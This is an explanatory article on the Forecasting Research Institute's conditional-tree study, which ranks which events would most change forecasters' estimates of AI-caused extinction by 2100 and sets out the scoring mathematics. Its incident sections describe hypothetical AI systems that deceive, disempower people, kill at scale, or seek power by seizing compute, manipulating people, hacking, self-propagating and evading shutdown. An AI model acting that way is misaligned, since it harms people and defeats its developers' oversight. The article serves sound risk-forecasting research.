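# Which Technical and Institutional Events AI-Risk Forecasters Found Most Informative in Conditional Trees

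## Conditional trees, the forecasters who rated them and how the nodes were chosen

A conditional tree is a diagram that connects a distant outcome with nearer events that would make it seem more or less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts, developed the format between May 2022 and October 2023. It tried the format on one subject, the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction before 2100. Estimates from people who have thought hard about this risk range from a small fraction of 1% to well above 10%. Waiting until 2100 to see who was right isn't practical, but events by 2030 or 2050 could change the estimates sooner if forecasters can say beforehand which events would do so.

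In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) observed that forecasting research had focused mostly on finding accurate forecasters and little on choosing what they should forecast. To address this, they collected candidate events, mostly from people who work on AI risk, wrote them up as precise questions, and had two small groups of forecasters supply the numbers needed to rank them by informativeness. The rankings depended a good deal on who the forecasters were and which questions they were given.

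### How a tree works

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a graph in which each point is an event and each link records how the outcome of one event changes the probability of the next. Each intermediate event is a node, a question with a yes or no answer. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for an infection. If the chance that a person has caught the disease starts at 10%, learning that she is vaccinated halves it to 5%, and then learning that she was exposed multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

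In the usual notation, P(U) is the probability that a forecaster gives the ultimate outcome, P(c) is the probability that a node resolves yes, and P(U|c) is the probability of the ultimate outcome if it does. Relative risk is P(U|c) divided by P(U), so it is 0.5 for the vaccination. The probabilities of the ultimate outcome on the yes and no branches, weighted by how likely each branch is, must average to P(U). If half the population is vaccinated and the vaccinated face a 5% chance, the unvaccinated must face 15% for the average to be 10%. A forecaster who would raise her P(U) if an event happened must therefore lower it, at least slightly, if the event doesn't happen.

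The links need not be causal. A vaccination changes a person's chance of infection, whereas a survey of AI researchers in 2030 might be informative only because of what it would reveal about the world. FRI allowed both kinds of link and did not ask its interviewees which they meant, so a highly rated node is worth watching but not necessarily worth trying to prevent.

### The ultimate question

All of FRI's trees lead to the same question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. FRI took the definition from its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the XPT ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in various global risks. Extinction means that the world's population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100. AI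 must be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This includes deaths from any event that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement in the year before it.

The definition is broad about causes. A deliberate pandemic would seem to count if AI had recently given essential help in designing the pathogen, so news from biology can bear on the question, as can news about AI systems with aims of their own. The population condition is narrow, and a catastrophe with a million survivors counts as a no. So does a future in which AI systems hold all the power and most of humanity lives on under them, though many people would also call that an existential disaster. A node that makes such futures more likely is informative only to the extent that the forecaster thinks they end in nearly everyone's death.

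### The interviewees and the raters

FRI wanted to interview both people who put the risk above 10% and people who put it below, and to include in each group some who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) or similarly transformative AI within 30 years and some who expected it later. It did not get this mix. It found its 21 experts by snowball sampling, in which early contacts recommend later ones, starting from its own networks and its funders' suggestions. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, while the median expert in the XPT had said 3%. FRI then added three superforecasters who had been especially active in the XPT and put the risk below 10%, bringing the number of interviewees to 24.

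McCaslin and colleagues say that testing the method did not require a representative sample. That seems right for their main purpose, which was to compare the method's questions with those from forecasting platforms. The sample is less suited to showing what AI experts in general would watch for, because most of the candidate events came from people worried about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited both groups of raters through another of its projects, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagreed about AI risk debated it at length. The eight skeptical superforecasters had all taken part in that project. Seven of them hold the official title from Good Judgment Inc., and the eighth has a comparable record. The eleven concerned experts came from the project's list of candidates, which FRI had drawn up from referrals by its funder and by the effective altruism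 community, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. In a forum reply about the results, FRI noted that these experts overlapped substantially with the "concerned" side of the adversarial collaboration. The two projects are therefore not independent sources on what such experts think.

On average, the skeptical superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.25%, and the concerned experts put it at 16.8%, about 67 times as high. With so few people in each group, one forecast can change the average substantially. One superforecaster's forecast of 1% made up about half of the group's total. When FRI surveyed seven of the eight superforecasters again between February and May 2024, that person had moved to 4.2% and another had moved from 0.1% to 0.4%. The other five had not changed their forecasts, and the group's figure was now 0.94%.

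The raters included no superforecasters who were worried about AI risk and no AI specialists who thought the risk negligible. If the groups rank the nodes differently, the cause could be their view of the risk, their forecasting skill or their professional training, and the study cannot separate these.

### From the interview to a question

Each interview was one-to-one and took about an hour. The interviewer explained the idea of a tree for up to ten minutes, asked for the interviewee's P(U) without discussing the reasons for it, and then asked for events that might happen by a first date, 2030 by default, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee had to think an event was at least 10% likely, though sometimes only on the assumption that an earlier node had resolved yes. After brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best candidate or joined several with "and" or "or", added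 detail, and gave a new estimate assuming that it happened. They then repeated the process for a second and a third date, initially 2050 and 2070. Those dates didn't suit people with short timelines, so FRI soon let interviewees propose their own. FRI also promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the "highest value" questions.

By default, interviewers followed a path of rising risk. They switched to events that would lower the risk mainly when an interviewee's estimate was already so high that it had little room to rise. They also noticed that interviewees preferred dramatic, improbable events to likelier, duller ones, and suspected that their own technique had encouraged this. On average, a node multiplied the interviewee's own estimate by 1.89, a smaller change than that preference might suggest. Interviewers usually did not ask how likely the chosen event was, beyond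 the 10% threshold. McCaslin and colleagues later regretted this, because without the event's probability, P(c), nobody can calculate how informative the interviewees themselves would have found their nodes.

The hour-long interview produced a loosely worded prompt. A team of eight writers then operationalized it, turning it into a question with exact criteria for yes and no. They tried to keep the interviewee's meaning while making the question easy to settle. They also changed thresholds or dropped conditions that would have made either answer too certain, because a question whose answer everyone already knows provides no information.

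The node FRI calls an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" (CX30) shows how much an idea can change between the interview and the finished question. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident short of catastrophe. The interviewee had imagined AI shutting many people out of control over their own lives in some important administrative domain, as with a blacklist, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question leaves out the inadequate response and resolves yes if any one of five things happens by 2030. One is that AI systems in some country cut at least 1% of the population off from a non-trivial part of their money for a year. Another is that they keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election. The other three concern travel, internet access, and housing or jobs. Forecasters who rated CX30 were therefore rating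 only the harm, and could imagine society responding well to it.

McCaslin and colleagues count 75 questions, but somebody could in principle settle only 60 of them. Their appendix lists 73 prompts, two of which the writers split in half to make 75. Fifteen have no operationalization, three because they were too similar to another prompt and twelve with only a note that nobody completed them.

The digits in each node's code give the year the interviewee had in mind, and the letters identify the interviewee. There are 24 different pairs of letters, one for each interview. CX30, CX50 and CX70 therefore come from the same person, and each ranked first in at least one of FRI's rankings.

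### Quick ratings and selection

Sixty questions at 20 minutes each would have taken 20 hours, so FRI filtered them first. The eight superforecasters gave snap judgments of P(c) and P(U|c), spending about a minute on each question. FRI used these to calculate a rough value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change her belief about the ultimate question. Instead of the concerned experts, this round used five "proxies", who were colleagues and collaborators of FRI who knew such experts well and guessed at their views. Each proxy ranked their top ten questions for each of three periods and gave snap judgments only for those.

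FRI wanted questions that each group found informative on its own, questions that both groups found informative, and questions with a high value of discrimination (VOD), meaning that the answer should change how much two forecasters disagree. To check the filter, it also drew one question per period at random from those that both groups had placed in their bottom half. It took one popular AI question per period from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The table shows how FRI chose each of the 13 questions in the main survey.

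| Question | Why FRI included it |
|---|---|
| **Up to 2030** | |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible (CQ30) | Highest VOI for the superforecasters |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (VL30) | Highest VOI for the proxies; second on VOD |
| AI arms race without a dominant actor (NG30) | Second-highest VOI for the proxies |
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot (CX30) | Highest VOD |
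| Deceptive AI warning shot (ZD30) | Fairly high VOI for both groups |
| AI autonomous purchasing (EX30) | Random pick from the bottom half |
| AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet (STQ9) | Popular platform question |
| **2031 to 2070** | |
| Power-seeking behavior warning shot (ZA50) | Highest VOI for the superforecasters |
| AI executives or very high research productivity (EX50) | Highest VOI for the proxies |
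| High AI investment, low safety indicators (VL70) | Second-highest VOI for the proxies |
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | Highest VOD |
| Failing social institutions (HS50) | Random pick from the bottom half |
| Human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 (STQ247) | Popular platform question |

Eleven of the 13 are tree nodes, and seven of those were chosen at least partly because of the proxies: the four that the proxies ranked first or second, the two with the highest VOD (which FRI computed between superforecasters and proxies), and the deception node. This reliance on the proxies matters because their guesses were a weak guide to the real experts' later answers.

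FRI filtered nodes by the median of the superforecasters' quick ratings, which one very high rating barely affects, but it ranked the careful ratings by their mean, which one such rating can raise a lot. This difference affected CX50, the node on whether AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response does little to prevent a repetition. In the quick round, its POM score (the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about the ultimate question that the node's answer should remove) averaged 6.82%. That was the highest of the six later nodes for which McCaslin and colleagues tabulate quick scores, but it was due to one rater, so CX50 was eliminated when FRI ranked the nodes by median. FRI restored it in a later survey, where the same superforecasters rated it highest of all the nodes. HB30, a node on AI in the control of nuclear weapons, was also eliminated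 and later restored. Other nodes that would have moved one superforecaster a great deal may well have been eliminated and never restored.

### The careful ratings

The main survey took place in July 2023, about two months after the quick round. The superforecasters answered all 13 questions, with instructions to spend around 20 minutes on each. For every question they gave P(c) and P(U|c), and separately estimated what the concerned experts would say. The experts, who had less time, each chose a version with three or six questions drawn at random from the 13. They gave only their own views, and four to six experts rated each question.

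The survey software checked each answer for coherence. The probability that a node comes out yes and extinction follows cannot exceed the total probability of extinction, so P(U|c) multiplied by P(c) cannot exceed P(U). For example, a superforecaster with a P(U) of 0.1% who thinks a node 20% likely cannot raise her estimate to 1% on a yes, because that path alone would contribute 0.2%. She can raise it at most fivefold, to 0.5%. Forecasters often broke this rule at first and had to revise their answers. The rule also means that only nodes a forecaster thinks improbable can have very large multipliers.

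Seven of the superforecasters later rated ten more questions in the same way: CX50, HB30 and eight further platform questions. FRI had picked these eight from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, mainly by how many people had engaged with them, and had excluded questions directly about extinction. The experts never saw CX50 or HB30. In total, 23 questions were carefully rated: 13 tree nodes and ten platform questions. The tree nodes came from nine of the 24 interviews.

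### The nodes that nobody rated with care

Among the absent nodes, those on interpretability stand out. Interpretability research tries to work out from a network's internals how it arrives at its outputs. Four interviewees proposed a node about it, and a fifth made it half of one. One asked whether there would be some great technical feat by 2027 (HP27a). FRI's writers turned this into either a capable system whose method looks safe to a panel of alignment researchers or progress that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah would place at or above the 80th percentile of expectations. Another node (ZZ27b) was about tools that can follow the decision process of the largest public language models. For a third (MD35), the leaders of the safety organization Redwood Research would have to report a 90th-percentile outcome in a 2035 poll. The fourth (ZA40c) was about a lack of progress. It would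 require the leadership of the AI company Anthropic to say that, by 2050, researchers still cannot explain the parts of leading language models as well as they can explain those of older image-recognition networks. The fifth interviewee paired a serious AI accident with Olah concluding that full interpretability remains out of reach (PV50).

Two institutional prompts were also changed or excluded before the survey. One interviewee imagined an AI disaster that frightens the United States, China and others into close cooperation on alignment, under a team that understands the extinction risk (MD40). The finished version leaves out the disaster and requires only an intergovernmental body by 2050 with a budget of at least $20 million, the United States and China among its members, and leaders whom alignment experts judge to understand the danger. Another interviewee's prompt was that by 2040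 the world has failed to build up adequate regulation in response to powerful AI (CG40). The writers never finished a question for it, and FRI's filter excluded every prompt without one, so CG40 was left out of the survey regardless of what the forecasters thought of it.

McCaslin and colleagues don't show how close these nodes came to selection, because they tabulate quick scores only for the 13 tree nodes that later received careful ratings. None of those 13 reads as good news. The closest to good news among the carefully rated questions is a platform question on whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (STQ205), and only superforecasters rated it. A ranking made from this list can compare kinds of bad news, but it gives very little evidence on whether forecasters would learn more from a breakthrough in interpretability,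 or a working agreement between the United States and China, than from any event on the list.

FRI again left out the omitted nodes when it put its questions to the public. The series that opened on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) page in August 2024 was built around the ultimate question and four nodes that had already scored well: CX30, VL30, ZA50 and CX50.

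## How to calculate a node's informativeness, and the full ranking

In the main survey, raters gave three numbers for each node: P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). The full ranking uses only these numbers. A node's informativeness is the average amount that its two possible answers would move a rater's belief in U, weighted by how likely each answer is, divided by the most that any information could be expected to move that belief.

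### From three probabilities to one score

FRI did not ask the raters what they would believe if a node resolved no. Their other answers settle it, because the yes and no branches must average to P(U):

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

A probability cannot be negative, so P(U|c) can be at most P(U) / P(c), which is the coherence limit that the survey software checked.

FRI's software package for these calculations, *voivod*, has one function for surveys that collect three probabilities and another for surveys that also collect P(U|not c). Asking for only three saves the raters some work, but their P(U|not c) is then calculated from the other answers, and they may never have considered that probability.

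The next step is to measure the size of each move. FRI used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, with p as the new belief and q as the old one, it is

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, D(p, q) is the improvement a forecaster should expect from reporting p instead of q, assuming that p is right. It is zero if the belief has not changed and positive if it has moved in either direction. It gives a lot of weight to proportional changes near zero. A move from 0.1% to 1% has a divergence nearly 70 times as large as a move from 40% to 41%, although the second is slightly larger in percentage points. That seems reasonable for a subject on which many forecasts are below 1%.

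The value of information is the average of the two divergences, weighted by the probability of each answer:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + [1 − P(c)] × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the node and the ultimate outcome. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* expresses it in code and explains it as how much a forecaster's joint probabilities for the two events differ from those she would give if the events were unrelated. The essay's method uses all four probabilities from the forecaster and accepts them even if they conflict, on the grounds that a conflict shows that thinking about the node changed her mind about the outcome. FRI instead sent incoherent answers back for revision, so its scores exclude any such change.

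Raw VOI is hard to compare between people, because those who are already nearly certain have little left to learn. The most informative thing anyone could learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself, and its VOI equals the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × log[1 − P(U)]

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Someone at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average, has an entropy of 0.025 bits, and someone at 16.8%, the concerned experts' average, has 0.65 bits, about 26 times as much. The POM score corrects for this by dividing VOI by the entropy:

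POM = VOI / H(U)

The base of the logarithm cancels out. A node that gave the forecaster no information would score 0%, and an oracle that revealed whether extinction will happen would score 100%. FRI developed the POM score after collecting the ratings, so the raters were not deliberately aiming for high scores.

Scores tend to be low even for nodes that would change a forecaster's estimate a lot. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the report on FRI's adversarial collaboration, gives two examples of a question that is 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle. In both, the forecaster thinks the event is 20% likely. A concerned forecaster who starts at 25% would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A skeptic who starts at 1% would rise to 3.37% if it happened and drop to 0.41% if it didn't. The formula gives POM scores of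 5.2% and 9.5%, respectively. If the event happened, either forecaster's estimate would change by a factor of at least three, but on average each question leaves more than 90% of the uncertainty in place.

### How one superforecaster reached 25%

For example, one superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance to the administrative disempowerment node (CX30), in which AI systems shut many people out of things like bank accounts or elections by 2030. If that event happened, the forecaster would have raised the extinction estimate to 10%. The coherence limit allowed anything up to 20%.

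The cases where the event happens contribute 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%, to the forecaster's total risk of 0.1%. That leaves 0.05% for the cases where it doesn't happen, so P(U|not c) is 0.05% divided by 99.5%, still about 0.05%. Moving from 0.1% to 10% on the yes branch gives a divergence of 0.529 bits, and moving from 0.1% to 0.05% on the no branch gives 0.00022 bits. Weighted by the branches' probabilities, 0.5% and 99.5%, these add up to a VOI of 0.00286 bits. The entropy at 0.1% is 0.01141 bits, so the VOI is 25.1% of the entropy. McCaslin and colleagues report 25%. They considered whether the rating was a coding error, such as a misplaced decimal point, but judged from its components that it was a genuine answer.

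So half of this forecaster's estimated risk of human extinction came from scenarios in which a 1-in-200 event happened. In the other 199 cases, the event would not happen, and the forecaster would only halve an already very small estimate.

The 25% is the average reduction in uncertainty over both answers, not the reduction from a yes. A yes would make this person far less certain, because 10% is much further from a settled answer than 0.1%, and the entropy would increase about fortyfold. The reduction comes entirely from the no. A footnote by McCaslin and colleagues equates the divergence on the yes branch with the fall in entropy on that branch, but the two are equal only when averaged over yes and no. FRI's interpretation of the POM score is still correct because the score uses that average.

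The other seven superforecasters thought the same event likelier, at 18% on average, but three of them said it would not change their estimate at all. For those three, P(U|c) and P(U|not c) both equal P(U), so both divergences and the score are zero, and would be even if they had thought the event 90% likely. The superforecasters' ratings of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 (STQ247), a platform question about a machine outscoring graduate students in an exam, follow nearly the same pattern. They gave it a 53% chance, their highest for any node in the main ranking, but its average multiplier was 1.0 and its average POM score was 0.14%.

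The coherence limit also caps the score of a likely node. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of a node's event at 50%. If the event happens, her estimate can at most double, to 0.2%, and only if she thinks extinction is impossible without the event. That node, a necessary condition for extinction, would score 8.8%. For a forecaster who puts the risk at 16.8%, a necessary condition with the same 50% chance would score 29.5%.

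McCaslin and colleagues prefer the POM score to raw VOI partly because, in their view, it does not penalize people with a low P(U). It removes most of the penalty, but not all of it. People who are nearly sure that extinction won't happen can get a very high score only if one of the node's two answers would surprise them. When a node is about as likely as not, a given percentage is therefore harder for a skeptical superforecaster to reach than for a concerned expert, so it is safer to compare ranks within each group than percentages between groups.

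### From individual scores to a group's score

FRI calculated a POM score for each rater and then took the arithmetic mean. The mean is sensitive to a single extreme rating, but McCaslin and colleagues defend it by arguing that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population.

Putting the group's average probabilities through the formula gives a different result from averaging the individual scores, sometimes a very different one. For extinction-level pathogens (CQ30), the superforecasters' averages were a P(U) of 0.25%, a P(c) of 39% and a relative risk of 1.9. Those averages give a score of 3.6%, but the mean of the individual scores is 1.37%, and the highest score from any superforecaster was 5.2%. The results differ because the formula isn't linear and the averages don't show which raters combined a high multiplier with a high or low probability.

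No single forecaster could consistently hold both of the group's averages for CX30. A P(c) of 16% limits the relative risk to about 6, but the mean relative risk is 13.4 because it combines one value of 100 with seven that average about 1. CX50, the node on AI systems killing more than a million people without an effective response, has the same inconsistency. The group's P(c) of 6% limits the relative risk to about 17, but the mean is 23.

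Calculating a node's score from the experts' average answers can make it too low or too high. The node on having no aligned AGI by 2070 (CX70) would score about 5% this way, but the mean of the individual scores is 14.71%. The node that combines high AI investment with poor safety indicators (VL70) would score about 43%, but the mean is 10.19%, so the order of the two nodes also changes. Recomputing the ranking requires the individual answers, which FRI has released as spreadsheets.

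FRI reported two further statistics as checks on the mean. One is the POM-z score. FRI calculated how many standard deviations each node's POM score lay above or below the same rater's average across nodes, then averaged the results over raters. This keeps people who give high scores to everything from having too much influence, which matters most for the experts, since each rated only a random three or six nodes. With so few nodes, though, an expert's z-score for one node depends partly on which others the expert happened to draw, because each rater's z-scores sum to zero.

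The other check, "pairwise wins", comes from a simulation that repeatedly resampled the ratings. It is the percentage of comparisons in which a node had a higher POM score than another node in its set. Among the superforecasters' later nodes, CX50 has a mean four times that of ZA50, the node on developers shutting down an AI system that seeks power. But ZA50 won 87% of its comparisons, while CX50 won 67%.

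The value of discrimination (VOD), which FRI used in choosing nodes for the survey, applies the same mathematics to a pair of forecasters. Their current disagreement is the divergence between their two values of P(U), taken in both directions because nobody knows which of them is right. The same measure gives their disagreement on each branch, and then

VOD = disagreement now − [P(c) × disagreement if yes + (1 − P(c)) × disagreement if no]

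If the two forecasters give different values of P(c), FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds. Dividing VOD by the current disagreement gives the percentage of that disagreement the node is expected to remove. Once they know the answer, the pair should expect to disagree less if VOD is positive and more if it is negative.

A node can have a negative VOD even if its happening would bring two people closer together. Suppose a skeptic is at 1%, an expert is at 20%, and both think the node is 10% likely. If the node happens, the skeptic would rise to 8%, while the expert would stay at 20% either way. The skeptic must then fall to 0.2% if it doesn't happen, which is the more likely outcome. On this measure, that drop widens the disagreement so much that the two should expect to end up about 40% further apart.

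### The ranking

The main ranking contains the 13 carefully rated tree nodes and the two platform questions from the main survey, ordered below by the superforecasters' mean POM score.

| Node | Year | Superforecasters: POM | Superforecasters: POM-z | Experts: POM | Experts: POM-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes mass deaths, ineffectual response (CX50) | 2050 | 6.34% | 0.08 | not rated | not rated |
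| Administrative disempowerment warning shot (CX30) | 2030 | 3.55% | 0.13 | 1.26% | 0.94 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (VL30) | 2030 | 1.68% | −0.04 | 0.64% | 0.16 |
| Power-seeking behavior warning shot (ZA50) | 2050 | 1.59% | 0.53 | 3.00% | 0.56 |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible (CQ30) | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.57 | 0.18% | −0.59 |
| Deceptive AI warning shot (ZD30) | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.23 | 0.85% | 0.10 |
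| AI involvement in nuclear arms (HB30) | 2030 | 0.68% | −0.07 | not rated | not rated |
| High AI investment, low safety indicators (VL70) | 2070 | 0.54% | 0.67 | 10.19% | −0.05 |
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 2070 | 0.37% | −0.21 | 14.71% | 0.53 |
| AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet (STQ9) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.00 | 0.15% | −0.41 |
| AI executives or very high research productivity (EX50) | 2050 | 0.26% | −0.17 | 1.12% | −0.59 |
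| Failing social institutions (HS50) | 2050 | 0.26% | −0.30 | 0.25% | −0.63 |
| AI arms race without a dominant actor (NG30) | 2030 | 0.26% | −0.28 | 0.37% | −0.33 |
| Human-machine intelligence parity (STQ247) | 2040 | 0.14% | −0.59 | 4.19% | 0.11 |
| AI autonomous purchasing (EX30) | 2030 | 0.02% | −0.55 | 0.98% | 0.06 |

This ranking excludes the eight platform questions that only superforecasters rated. Their mean POM scores ranged from 0.00% to 0.28%. The question on OpenAI solving superintelligence alignment (STQ205) scored highest and would rank above the bottom six nodes in the table.

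The superforecasters' ranking changes a lot depending on the statistic. CX50 is first by POM score and sixth by POM-z, while VL70 is eighth by POM score and first by POM-z. ZA50 and CQ30 are in the top five on both.

Both groups rated 13 of the 15 nodes, and three of those are in both groups' top six by POM score. Administrative disempowerment (CX30) ranks first for the superforecasters and fifth for the experts, the power-seeking shutdown (ZA50) ranks third and fourth, and high investment with low safety indicators (VL70) ranks sixth and second. This overlap is about what chance would produce, since two random rankings of the 13 nodes would share 2.8 of their top six on average. The rank correlation across all 13 is about 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so one group's ranking is almost no help in predicting the other's.

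McCaslin and colleagues also list four nodes on which the groups had "nearly opposite opinions":

| Node | Superforecasters' rank of 13 | Experts' rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible (CQ30) | 4 | 12 |
| Human-machine intelligence parity (STQ247) | 12 | 3 |
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 7 | 1 |
| AI autonomous purchasing (EX30) | 13 | 7 |

The description fits the first two well. The other two are milder cases, since seventh out of 13 is the middle rank. Autonomous purchasing looks more like a reversal among the seven 2030 nodes that both groups rated, where the experts ranked it second and the superforecasters ranked it last.

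For two of the four, the groups also disagreed about the direction of the update. If a panel of experts judged extinction-level pathogens to be feasible, the superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction would rise by an average factor of 1.9, while the experts' estimates would fall to an average of 0.8 times their current level. If there were no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by a factor of 1.5 and the superforecasters' would fall to 0.8 times their current level. POM scores are positive whichever way a belief moves, so two groups can both give a node a high score even if it would move their estimates in opposite directions.

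## Incident nodes: harms, deception and power-seeking

Four of the 13 carefully rated tree nodes are incidents, in which an AI system does something harmful or alarming and people find out. They include the superforecasters' two highest-scoring nodes and the experts' highest-scoring node for 2030. McCaslin and colleagues report that ten of the 21 experts and all three superforecasters proposed nodes about concrete harm from AI in their interviews.

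The table shows how likely each group thought the four nodes were and how much a yes would multiply the group's estimate of extinction risk. A node's pairwise wins come only from comparisons with other nodes from the same period, either up to 2030 or from 2031 to 2070.

| Node | Group | P(c) | Mean relative risk | POM score | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | Superforecasters | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 83% |
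| | Experts | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% | 87% |
| Mass deaths, ineffectual response (CX50) | Superforecasters | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | 67% |
| | Experts | not rated | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| Power-seeking shutdown (ZA50) | Superforecasters | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 87% |
| | Experts | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% | 47% |
| Deceptive AI (ZD30) | Superforecasters | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 64% |
| | Experts | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% | 66% |

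### Administrative disempowerment by 2030 (CX30)

CX30 resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any one of the following in a single country:

- keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election, or throw out their votes;
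- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months, for example through flight bans or revoked passports;
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for three months;
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to some kind or area of housing or employment for a year.

FRI's question writers added real cases for scale. In the United States, about 81,000 people were on the No Fly List in 2016, and felons who have lost the vote make up about 2.5% of the voting-age population. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. That is more than one account for every hundred people in the country, but the freezes would count for CX30 only if they lasted a year and AI systems were responsible for them.

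None of the five conditions requires the AI to act against the wishes of the people who run it. A government that used AI to enforce a blacklist or block large parts of the internet could satisfy CX30 while its systems did what it wanted. A national banking system with an overzealous fraud filter could also satisfy it. The interviewee's example was a blacklist, so the interviewee may have had repression in mind. But repression by a government that controls its AI is much weaker evidence about extinction than an AI that has escaped human control, and a yes on CX30 would not distinguish between them. This might partly explain why several superforecasters thought the event fairly likely but still would not have changed their estimates.

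The superforecasters' high score depends almost entirely on the one forecaster who gave the node 25%. The experts also had an outlier, who thought the event only 5% likely and would have tripled their estimate if it happened. But the other experts rated CX30 well enough that it won 87% of its comparisons and had the highest POM-z score of any node the experts saw.

Public forecasts of the event vary as widely as those in the study. In January 2025, the Metaculus community forecast for *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was 7.9%, from 16 forecasters. In December 2025, Manifold's market of the same name was at 34%, with a handful of traders. Some of the spread is probably noise from small groups, but people may also have had different culprits in mind.

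### Why a warning shot would raise the estimate at all

The concerned experts would nearly double their estimates if CX30 happened. A reader of FRI's forum post about the study found this surprising. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, which should raise the estimate, but it could also scare companies, governments and the public into taking the risk seriously, which should lower it. He didn't think it was obvious which effect was larger. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding warning shots, in which case an incident would be weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

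The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) replied that the sample was small. It also suggested that the experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful reaction, or might think it especially hard to recover from. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants had considered a different question, about escalating warning shots that kill many people or cause great damage. They would have lowered their estimates if the answer were yes, mostly for the reasons the reader gave.

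The experts' answers on CX30 therefore depend on a guess about how society would respond. The interviewee had specified a poor response, such as a bad workaround or security theater, which would have removed that guess. Omitting this condition made the question easier for forecasters but considerably less informative, because the response determines whether a warning shot is good or bad news.

### A million deaths and an ineffectual response by 2050 (CX50)

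For the same interviewee's CX50, the writers kept the response. All three of these conditions must hold by 2050:

1. AI systems cause the deaths of more than a million people, in one incident or in related incidents within a single year.
2. A panel of experts finds that the deaths were not the intention of any human with at least nominal control over the relevant decisions.
3. Within two years, a panel finds that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar incident in the following three years by less than 10%.

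The interviewee had imagined powerful AI systems controlling much of the physical world, with lethal results. The examples were a loss of human control over military equipment, a war caused by AI, and some other deadly accident. The second condition excludes a government deliberately using AI to kill people, so CX50 doesn't have CX30's ambiguity about repression.

The third condition makes a high relative risk much more likely. A forecaster would normally revise her estimate after a catastrophe on this scale because of both the danger it revealed and the reaction it provoked, but CX50 resolves "yes" only if the reaction has largely failed. If AI systems killed a million people and governments then responded well, the answer would be "no". The "no" branch therefore includes futures without a catastrophe as well as those in which a catastrophe led to effective action.

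Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* separates these cases. In May 2026 it showed a 66% chance of extinction after an AI catastrophe with an insufficient response and a 4% chance after one with a sufficient response. It had so few traders that these percentages are unreliable forecasts, but they illustrate how much of the increase in risk implied by CX50 could come from the response rather than the deaths.

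Other interviewees also combined harm with a poor response, and some of the resulting nodes use a repeat of the harm as the sign of a poor response. "Warning shots" (JL50) requires an AI-caused event that kills at least 200 people or does $2 billion in damage, followed by another at least two years later. "Repeated AI harms" (HS40) requires a large company's AI systems to cause 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and then a comparable event within five years. Repetition is easier to observe than a panel's estimate of how far the risk has fallen. But it's a slower signal, and luck could prevent a second disaster even if nobody had done anything useful.

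### Shutting down a system that seeks power by 2050 (ZA50)

The prompt for ZA50 was short: power-seeking behavior, with "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". In the finished question, AI developers must try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, whether they choose to or a regulator forces them. Before that, the system must have done at least one of seven things autonomously:

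- requisitioned a large amount of computing resources;
- opened or taken control of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- attempted to manipulate people into acting on its behalf;
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a manufacturing plant;
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons;
- taken steps to propagate itself, or to get around attempts by its developers or users to curtail it;
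- engaged in hacking.

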